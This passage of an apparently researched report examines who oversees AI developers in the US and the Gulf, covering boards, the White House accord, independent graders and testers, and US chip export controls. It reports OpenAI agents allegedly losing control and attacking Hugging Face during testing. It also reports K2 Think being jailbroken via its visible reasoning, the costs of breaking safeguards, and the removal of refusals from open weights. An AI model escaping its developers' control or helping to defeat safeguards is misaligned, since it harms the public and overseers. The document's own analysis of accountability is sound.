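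OpenAI's safety committee is formally independent, but there are reasons to doubt its independence in practice. Altman sat on the foundation's board when the restructuring closed in October 2025, and most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. The committee is not known to have blocked a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have insisted on that decision or only been told about it.

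Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is sensible advice, but outsiders will mostly be unable to see his own work on the committee.

The power to delay a release also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times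 during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing the foundation as well as the company. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case reaches discovery, it could reveal how many of those incidents the safety committee knew about, and when.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic designed its board to avoid a repeat of OpenAI's crisis. A Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, but they cannot use it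 to vote out the directors the trust has chosen.

The trust has less power to stop a release. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it doesn't run the company day to day. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. The trustees also depend on what Anthropic tells them. Under the version of its safety framework in force for most of 2025, Amodei and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the trust.

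Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two outside members, Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is Dario Amodei's sister and chairs the board. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust then chose one of five directors. The trust has gained a good deal of power since, but it has never publicly used that power against the founders.

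At Meta and xAI, the founder controls the shareholder votes as well as the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose recent stock market flotation concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Neither company has a board that is independent of its founder, and G42's board has something in common with theirs.

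### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) promised to strengthen this kind of oversight when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Each is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have "an independent committee of the board of directors" receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

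The accord doesn't require a public report, doesn't require that the committee be able to stop a release, and doesn't define independence. Under stock exchange rules, independence depends mainly on whether a director works for the company or does business with it, so Meta could fill the committee with people who meet those rules but owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

The auditors have a similar problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave out the major risks. She runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the gaps are easy to confirm in the accord's text. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

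Nobody can enforce the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might pursue a company that falsely claimed to comply, but not one that simply had no committee.

The accord has still had some effect. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's own rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which the accord neglects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman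 promised in September, before the accord existed.

### Who can overrule G42's managers?

G42 did not sign the accord, although it had already promised outside audits in its own safety framework. Its safety committees have access to information and some power to stop a project, but their members answer to the chief executive, Peng Xiao. When G42 announced its Frontier AI Governance Board in 2025, it named four members, all of them employees: its chief responsible AI officer, its head of technology risk, its general counsel and its head of responsible AI. The Executive Council, which ranks above the other committees, "derives its authority from the CEO", according to G42's transparency report.

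The Review Committee, which can halt projects, is independent in a narrower sense. G42 says the committee has no conflict of interest with any team in the group, so a product team shouldn't be able to approve its own model. That would help if a team wanted to skip a biological test to meet a deadline, but much less if Xiao wanted to skip it.

The Executive Council can bypass Xiao because it also reports to G42's board of directors and, when required, to its shareholders. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs the board and can presumably overrule any manager in the company. It is much less clear who inside G42 could overrule him. He is a brother of the UAE's president, serves as national security adviser, and chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council.

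Of G42's large outside shareholders, Microsoft has the best claim to independence from the people who run G42. Mubadala is an Abu Dhabi state fund. Silver Lake is an American private equity firm, but Mubadala bought a small stake in it in 2020. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 uses Microsoft's technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took the seat. Xiao cannot dismiss Smith, who as a director should be able to ask for test results.

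Smith could object to a release, but a single director usually can't block one. He would also owe G42 confidentiality, so he probably couldn't explain his objection publicly. Microsoft has commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel, because it is investing billions of dollars in data centres in the UAE and G42 is its main partner there. No public account of Microsoft's audit rights suggests that they cover tests for biological or cyber risks. Smith is an outsider on the board, which is more than Meta's shareholders have obtained, but he is there mainly to protect Microsoft's technology and investment. American influence may grow, since G42 executives have reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies.

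### Owner, regulator and customer

TII and Humain have no known equivalent of Microsoft's seat. TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, founded DarkMatter. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and its owner, the Public Investment Fund. Neither developer is known to have a safety committee with members from outside the state.

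MBZUAI is a partial exception. Its first board of trustees, which Abu Dhabi announced in 2019, included foreign academics such as Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had reputations and jobs elsewhere, so they could have resigned without losing much. But a university's trustees normally oversee budgets and senior appointments, and there is no sign that MBZUAI's trustees review models before release.

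The same few people also appear on different sides of the relationship between developer and government.

| Developer | Who owns or controls it | Who makes AI policy | The state as customer or funder | Who has more than one role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon (chair), with Mubadala, Microsoft and Silver Lake among the shareholders | Abu Dhabi's AI council | Abu Dhabi's government buys its cloud services | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and the AI council; Xiao runs G42 and joined the council in 2024 |
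| TII | Advanced Technology Research Council | Abu Dhabi's AI council | Abu Dhabi's government funds its research | Al Bannai heads TII's parent body and joined the AI council in 2024 |
| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi's government | Abu Dhabi's AI council | Abu Dhabi's government funds the university | Khaldoon Al Mubarak has chaired the trustees, runs Mubadala and became the AI council's vice-chair in 2024 |
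| Humain | Public Investment Fund | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Ministries and state companies are natural customers | The crown prince chairs Humain, the fund and the authority, and heads the government as prime minister |

The overlap is greatest at Humain. Suppose an official at the Saudi Data and AI Authority discovered that Humain had released a model without a safety test. The official's superiors answer to the crown prince, who also chairs Humain and leads the government that might stop buying from it. He might well order Humain to run the test, but if he chose not to, no other Saudi institution could easily overrule him.

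Abu Dhabi's AI council could in principle be stricter with TII than with G42, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 but not TII. Rivalry between state developers might also make officials more willing to find fault. But Al Bannai and Xiao are both on the council, so each developer has had a voice in any rule that would bind it.

American officials also have conflicts of interest, since federal agencies buy AI services from the companies they oversee. But no American official is known to chair OpenAI or Anthropic, and California can sue a company that the federal government would rather leave alone. Outsiders can also learn much more about who controls Anthropic than about who controls G42. Anthropic's prospectus states who can remove which directors, and investors can sue if it is materially false. G42 is privately held and has published nothing as detailed, so outsiders have to guess at some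 of its board's formal powers.

### Gulf stakes in Western developers

Some of the people who control Gulf developers are also shareholders in Western ones. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. MGX has since bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so he has an interest in the success of three of G42's competitors.

| Developer | Publicly known investors linked to Gulf states | Who chooses most of the board |
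|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, from 2024 | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority, from 2025; MGX, from 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| xAI | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority and Oman Investment Authority, from 2024; Humain, with $3 billion in 2026 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |

No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat or a veto at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The arrangements that limit ordinary shareholders' power also limit the funds' power. Even if MGX bought every share Anthropic offers to the public, it could not outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. Microsoft therefore has more formal power at G42 than any Gulf fund is known to have at these three developers.

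Investors can influence a company without formal power over it. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it still helped to bring Altman back. A Gulf fund could have similar influence over a developer that needed its money for the next funding round or its land and electricity for data centres. In a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Amodei said he wanted investment from the Gulf to be purely financial, but warned that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give the investors soft power over the company. He decided to seek the money anyway because he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it.

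## What can campaigners and independent testers see?

Outsiders without shares, board seats or subpoena power can read a developer's policies, question it in public and test its models. Campaign groups and think tanks mostly read and question, so they depend on documents and on companies that reply, while testers need the model itself. Gulf developers attract little attention from campaigners, but several give testers more to work with than Anthropic does.

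### Who grades the developers

The best-known scorecard is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

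| Developer | Grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The index covers no Gulf developer. The institute looked for companies with highly ranked models and continued investment in new ones, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in Asia, but three Chinese companies already meet that regional requirement. Leaving out the Gulf developers is reasonable because their models are probably far behind the frontier. The institute plans to add more regions.

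The Gulf developers' absence from the index still matters, because a graded company receives a questionnaire, written recommendations and calls from reporters. Mistral ignored the survey despite repeated requests. But when the news agency AFP asked Mistral about ranking last, the company replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The answer is thin, but others can now dispute it. G42 has published a safety framework, which Mistral and the three Chinese companies have not, but it has no grade to defend or improve.

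Grading G42 fairly would also be difficult. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It credits investigative journalism with exposing practices that companies had not disclosed, but Gulf press law makes such stories much rarer. Two of its indicators cover publicly reported safety incidents and a company's record with whistleblowers. A Gulf developer might have nothing under either, and a grader could mistake the lack of reports for a clean record. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation so they could judge Chinese companies in context. They would need a similar guide to what reporters and employees in the Gulf can safely disclose.

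The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, covers two Gulf developers, G42 and TII, in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 the group announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F. TII had no known framework, so it was presumably one of the six.

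Jimmy Pham, the group's program manager, warned that companies could benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping those promises. TII had already gained some of that benefit at home. In *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, Stickings (2024) reported in The National that two UAE developers had signed up to standards meant to stop AI "from taking a dangerous turn".

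The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to and alleged violations of AI companies' safety policies. One case dates from February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that the group asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

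The Midas Project needed only a public promise, a public test score and a press office that answered email. It could now ask G42 a similar question about K2 Think V2, and no Emirati law could stop a group in San Francisco from publishing the answer or the refusal. But the cases Gallagher describes all concern Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Part of the gap in scrutiny therefore exists because Western campaigners choose to look elsewhere, and they could narrow it with fairly little effort.

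### Independent groups and academics in the Gulf

A campaign group based in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could meet the developers' staff and follow local politics much more closely, but it would first need a licence. In the UAE, a 2008 law barred associations and their members from interfering in politics or in matters affecting state security. When the country's associations of jurists and teachers joined a public appeal for democratic reform in 2011, the government replaced their elected boards with its own appointees. A 2023 law replaced the 2008 one, but associations still need a licence.

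In 2012 the UAE also closed the local offices of two foreign groups: the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which has ties to Germany's Christian Democrats.

Saudi Arabia's 2015 law on associations lets the authorities refuse a licence to any group they think would harm national unity. Working without a licence is dangerous. In 2013 a Saudi court ordered the Saudi Civil and Political Rights Association, an unlicensed human rights group, to close and sentenced two of its founders to ten years or more in prison.

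Neither country wrote these rules with AI in mind. A group that taught schools to use chatbots safely might well get a licence and even public money. But if it announced that TII had missed its Seoul deadline, it would be criticising a government body, and officials would decide whether that counted as politics.

University researchers also risk prison. Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, went to the UAE in 2018 to study its security policy. A court there sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him days later. Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, received a 34-year sentence in 2022 for posts on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

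Hedges was studying security and al-Shehab had supported jailed activists, so their cases may be poor evidence of the risks of technical research. AI safety is an accepted subject in Abu Dhabi. In 2023, researchers at MBZUAI helped to publish Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that a safe model should refuse. A professor there can probably publish a new way to test chatbots without trouble. It would take more courage to write that the university had released a model its managers knew to be unsafe. Professors elsewhere also hesitate to embarrass their employers, but those at MBZUAI work for the state.

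### How close testers can get

Testers abroad face few of these legal risks, and what they can learn depends mainly on how much access they have.

| Access | What a tester can learn | Western developers | Gulf developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product refuses dangerous requests | All the large developers | Chat services for K2 Think, Falcon and ALLaM |
| Published weights | What the model can do once its safeguards are gone | Mistral and Meta, for many models; OpenAI, for a few | Falcon, Jais and the K2 models; a smaller version of ALLaM |
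| Access before release | Whether a model is dangerous while the developer can still hold it back | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for some models | No known case |
| Outside staff inside the company | How the developer tests, including on unreleased models | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | No known case; G42 has promised outside audits |

Testers can make useful comparisons with only ordinary access. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading American models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Testers could run the same kind of test on Gulf models such as K2 Think or ALLaM.

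But a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it and withholds it. A tester with the weights can often find out by training the model to stop refusing and then measuring what it can do. That measurement is close to what a capability threshold covers, since G42's biological threshold depends on what a model would enable a beginner to do. A tester with only the public interface could easily underestimate a model's abilities.

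Published weights also let testers work without the developer's goodwill. A company can close the account of someone who probes its chatbot, or decline to invite a critical laboratory to test its next model. TII has no such control over a researcher in London who has already downloaded Falcon. She can publish her results without showing them to TII first, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the test on the same weights. In Bovens's terms, a laboratory can do part of the questioning without an answer from the company.

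Hardware is the main practical obstacle. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the largest Falcon-H1 model needs about 68 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single high-end chip. The largest K2 Horizon model needs about 750 gigabytes, which means renting a large server. A university laboratory could do that for a short study.

Publishing a model's weights makes it less safe, because a criminal can remove the safeguards as easily as a tester can. Open-weight models may also behave worse to begin with. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they did worst in a tracker of how leading models act as autonomous agents. Publishing the weights makes it easier for others to discover such problems, but much harder for the developer to fix them.

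Outsiders also keep this access only while Gulf developers keep publishing model weights. There are signs that they intend to. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42 joined the alliance in July 2026 and that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential". However, G42's framework would bar it from releasing the weights of any model that needed more than the lowest level of protection against theft. If G42 followed that rule, outsiders would lose this access when its models became dangerous.

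Western developers with closed models have partly made up for the restricted access by letting outside groups test some models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done this with groups such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and its agreements with four assessors followed in November.

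An evaluator inside a company could ask for the results of the biological test and learn that nobody had run it. How useful this is depends on what the company agrees to show and whether the evaluator may publish its findings. METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, but neither is known to have tested a G42 model before release or to have worked inside the company since.

### What outsiders found in K2 Think

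K2 Think gave outsiders their best chance so far to examine a prominent Gulf model. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched it on 9 September 2025 as an open-source system with 32 billion parameters and claimed it outperformed reasoning models twenty times its size. Users could also read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many developers hide.

Within hours of K2 Think's release, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful instructions. The model's visible reasoning helped him do it, according to Çıtak (2025), in *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*. Polyakov's company sells AI security, so a quick success against a famous new model was good advertising. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat his result, which anyone can do because the model is open.

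K2 Think's failure was not unusual, since researchers had by then broken the safeguards of most leading models. A 32-billion-parameter model could also probably give an attacker little help that was not available elsewhere. Readers of MBZUAI's technical report had some warning, because its safety tests showed that the model was better at refusing openly harmful requests than at resisting deliberate tricks.

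A few days after the launch, researchers at ETH Zurich challenged the claims about K2 Think's performance. They found that some of the problems used to test the model had also appeared in its training data, and they objected to how its developers had compared it with rivals. They could check for overlap because the training data was public. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on the developer's own account.

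Two groups in Europe and Israel found problems with K2 Think and published them within a week, without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi for permission. If MBZUAI or G42 answered either criticism in detail, the answer attracted much less attention than the criticism, and no regulator or customer is known to have made them explain themselves. They kept K2 Think available, and MBZUAI announced a second version in January 2026. Outsiders can test whether the old attacks still work on the new version. The developers could change the chat service at any time, but they could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

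As with any open-weight model, neither group could tell from the weights whether anyone had tested K2 Think for biological risks before its launch. Weights also contain no record of incidents during testing, such as the Gemini break-ins, or of models that a developer keeps to itself. Unreleased models may be a bigger problem for outsiders in the Gulf than elsewhere, because a state-linked developer could build a powerful model for a ministry and never publish it.

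### Abu Dhabi's own proposals

Faisal Al Bannai, a senior Emirati official whose government council oversees TII, told a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026 that the organisation building a model should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe. He called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He considered testing the practical alternative to slowing down, which he expected no country to do.

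Al Bannai wants scrutiny to depend on how people use a model, so one that helps run a hospital would get more than one that writes emails. This suits TII, which he said had moved away from the largest models towards smaller, specialised ones. It fits less well with the Seoul commitments, which are about what a model can do. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if its developer sold it as an email assistant.

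The interviewer, Becky Anderson of CNN, asked Al Bannai about checks and balances when a government is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. He acknowledged the tension but said that nobody would wait for a perfect system of governance. As Khaleej Times reported it, his proposal had no named testing body and no date. TII could start without either. It could give an outside laboratory its next Falcon model before release, let the laboratory publish whatever it found, and finally publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

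Abu Dhabi already has one institution that might do some of this work, the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which G42, MBZUAI and Microsoft set up. G42 expects it to become one of the largest institutes in its field, with a particular interest in countries often left out of the debate about responsible AI.

G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders, but G42 is one of them, so outsiders need a way to check. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, share their governance or depend on them for business. The foundation could answer the same questions by publishing who pays for it, who appoints its directors and whether a founder can block a publication. A critical report from the foundation on a K2 or Microsoft model would be even better evidence of its independence.

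G42 and Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software, signed a preliminary deal in February 2026 to offer risk-monitoring tools, policy design and training to governments and businesses (Essaid, *G42 and Credo AI partner to embed 'Responsible AI' across Global South*). The announcement mentions no role for Credo AI in examining G42's own models, so the deal is not evidence of outside testing. Credo AI would also be a poor choice for the outside audit that G42 has promised, because it is G42's business partner.

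## Do foreign chip suppliers and governments fill the gap?

American officials have more power over G42 than any campaigner or outside tester does, because G42 needs American chips. To get them, the company has removed Chinese equipment, given Microsoft audit rights and agreed to help Washington monitor who uses its data centres. But these measures are meant to keep American technology away from China, and no publicly known condition requires G42 to test a model for dangerous abilities.

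### How Washington came to monitor G42

Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of these chips. By 2023 American officials feared that G42's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies could give China access to advanced technology.

G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in April 2024, according to TNW. The investment came with a binding agreement, backed by the US and Emirati governments, on how G42 would secure and use American technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. G42 therefore faces a possible penalty that no Emirati official controls. But Microsoft, which is G42's shareholder and business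 partner, would have to choose to bring the claim, and the full agreement is not public.

The Biden administration licensed some Nvidia chips for G42, but under President Trump the company had to negotiate again. In October 2025 BIS cleared chip exports to American companies operating in the UAE but left G42 out. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was to monitor their compliance.

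Most of Washington's leverage over G42 comes from chips the company has not yet received. A one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), and G42 is building a campus planned for five gigawatts. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer that wants to keep up has to return to its supplier.

The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements. Soliman called them a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them, mainly so that companies could plan. Publication would also let outsiders check whether the requirements mention model testing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has been more open about sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out conditions for certain chips, including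 customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

G42 calls its security and monitoring controls the Regulated Technology Environment. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes how G42 protects its data centres. The computing equipment is physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an intruder cannot use a weakness in a camera to reach the servers. G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and doesn't let Chinese nationals work in the data centres. Sensors and software record activity throughout the buildings, and a jump in computing use might show that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

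Much of this description comes from G42, which was seeking an export licence at the time. After the US and UAE governments met in March 2026, the US State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as "already operational", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is better evidence than a G42 press release, but no inspection report is public.

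In February 2026 G42 announced another system to control how American chips are used. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* presents it as an attempt to reassure Washington. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". American officials would use it to confirm that nobody was using G42's chips in breach of export rules.

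By April the State Department was describing the common operating picture as something G42 and its American partners were still exploring. It is unclear whether American officials now see live data or only what G42 chooses to send them. If G42 controls the data, the system is closer to self-reporting than to inspection. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, objects that G42's leading role in the project lets it help define the standards for its own chip purchases.

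### What the 2026 rules require

BIS relaxed its control over G42 on 10 July 2026. Until then, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, and BIS could attach conditions to the licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) now lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive these chips without a licence. BIS gave the same permission to eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

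G42's permission ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, while the American companies' permission has no end date. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, the decision would depend on American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance.

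The rule does not require model testing, a published safety framework or a delay to dangerous releases. It also attaches no new security or reporting conditions to G42's licence-free purchases. The November 2025 licence conditions presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under that licence, but they do not cover shipments that need no licence. Other agreements may cover the newer chips. In its statement on the March meeting, for example, the State Department tied continued supply to "demonstrable security compliance". BIS could also refuse to renew G42's approval if dissatisfied.

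UAE government agencies also get licence-free access, with no expiry date. State-owned corporations do not, nor do the agencies' contractors or grantees. TII is part of an Abu Dhabi government body, so it might qualify as an agency, and MBZUAI might be able to argue that it does too. If TII does qualify, it could buy advanced chips for longer than G42 can, without making any of G42's concessions.

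Humain gains nothing from the July rule. BIS still enforces its licence requirement for Saudi Arabia, so Humain should still need permission to buy chips. For now, BIS probably has a more direct hold over Humain than over G42, and could add conditions each time Humain wants more chips.

A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers customers who rent chips remotely. BIS requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The exporter must be able to show that the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the Chinese use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had already noted in July that G42's approval does not override controls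 of this kind, so the customer checks should apply to G42's data centres.

The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. The Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of closed models' weights and set minimum security standards for some foreign data centres, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it, according to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It was still the closest American export law had come to regulating models as well as chips, although it controlled where the weights could go and did not require anyone to test what the models could do.

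### What inspectors of chips would miss

American controls and G42's safety framework overlap on physical and computer security and on little else.

| What an outsider might want to know | American chip controls | G42's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Have any chips gone to China? | The main purpose | Not covered |
| Who is using the chips? | Screening of customers and staff | Monitoring for misuse of deployed models |
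| Could someone steal a model's weights? | Data centre security helps to prevent it | Stronger protection for more capable models |
| Is someone training a very large model? | G42's monitoring might reveal it | Regular capability tests, if the model is G42's own |
| Could the model help someone build a biological weapon? | No known condition | Testing against a capability threshold |
| Should G42 delay or limit the release? | No known condition | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |

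Suppose G42 trained a powerful model on American chips and released it without the biological test it had promised. An American inspector might still find every chip in place, every customer properly screened and no sign of Chinese access. G42 would pass and could truthfully tell customers that it met Washington's security requirements, which some might take as evidence that the model was safe.

The monitoring could still reveal a large model that G42 built for a ministry and never published, because the training run would probably show up in the data centre's records. American officials with access to those records could learn that the model existed and ask about it. But they would not have to tell the public, and might prefer not to embarrass a military partner.

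Two unpublished documents, the assurance agreement and the November 2025 licence conditions, might cover model safety. When Microsoft announced its investment in 2024, it said the agreement covered the "responsible development and deployment of AI". This could include testing, but it could equally mean general principles of the sort most large companies already have. The department described the licence conditions as security and reporting requirements, which doesn't suggest capability tests.

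The Commerce Department could add such a condition fairly easily, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks. BIS could make the April 2027 renewal of G42's approval depend on the company giving the centre access to new models before release. A biological weapon built with help from an Emirati model would threaten Americans too, so the condition would fit the rule's national security test. But BIS would be requiring more of G42 than federal law requires of OpenAI or Anthropic, which might be hard to defend while Washington is promoting American AI exports.

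### If G42 became an American company

G42 has reportedly considered selling part of itself to keep its supply of chips. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*). In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, and that another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to TNW. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, nobody had made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

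The July rule does not define a "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the clause to mean that G42 and Core42 must have their headquarters in the United States or reapply. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such language. They couldn't tell whether G42 would need to register in an American state, sell a majority stake or put its sensitive work under a separate American board. The Commerce Department did not answer EnterpriseAM's questions, and G42 stressed its existing American partners and shareholders.

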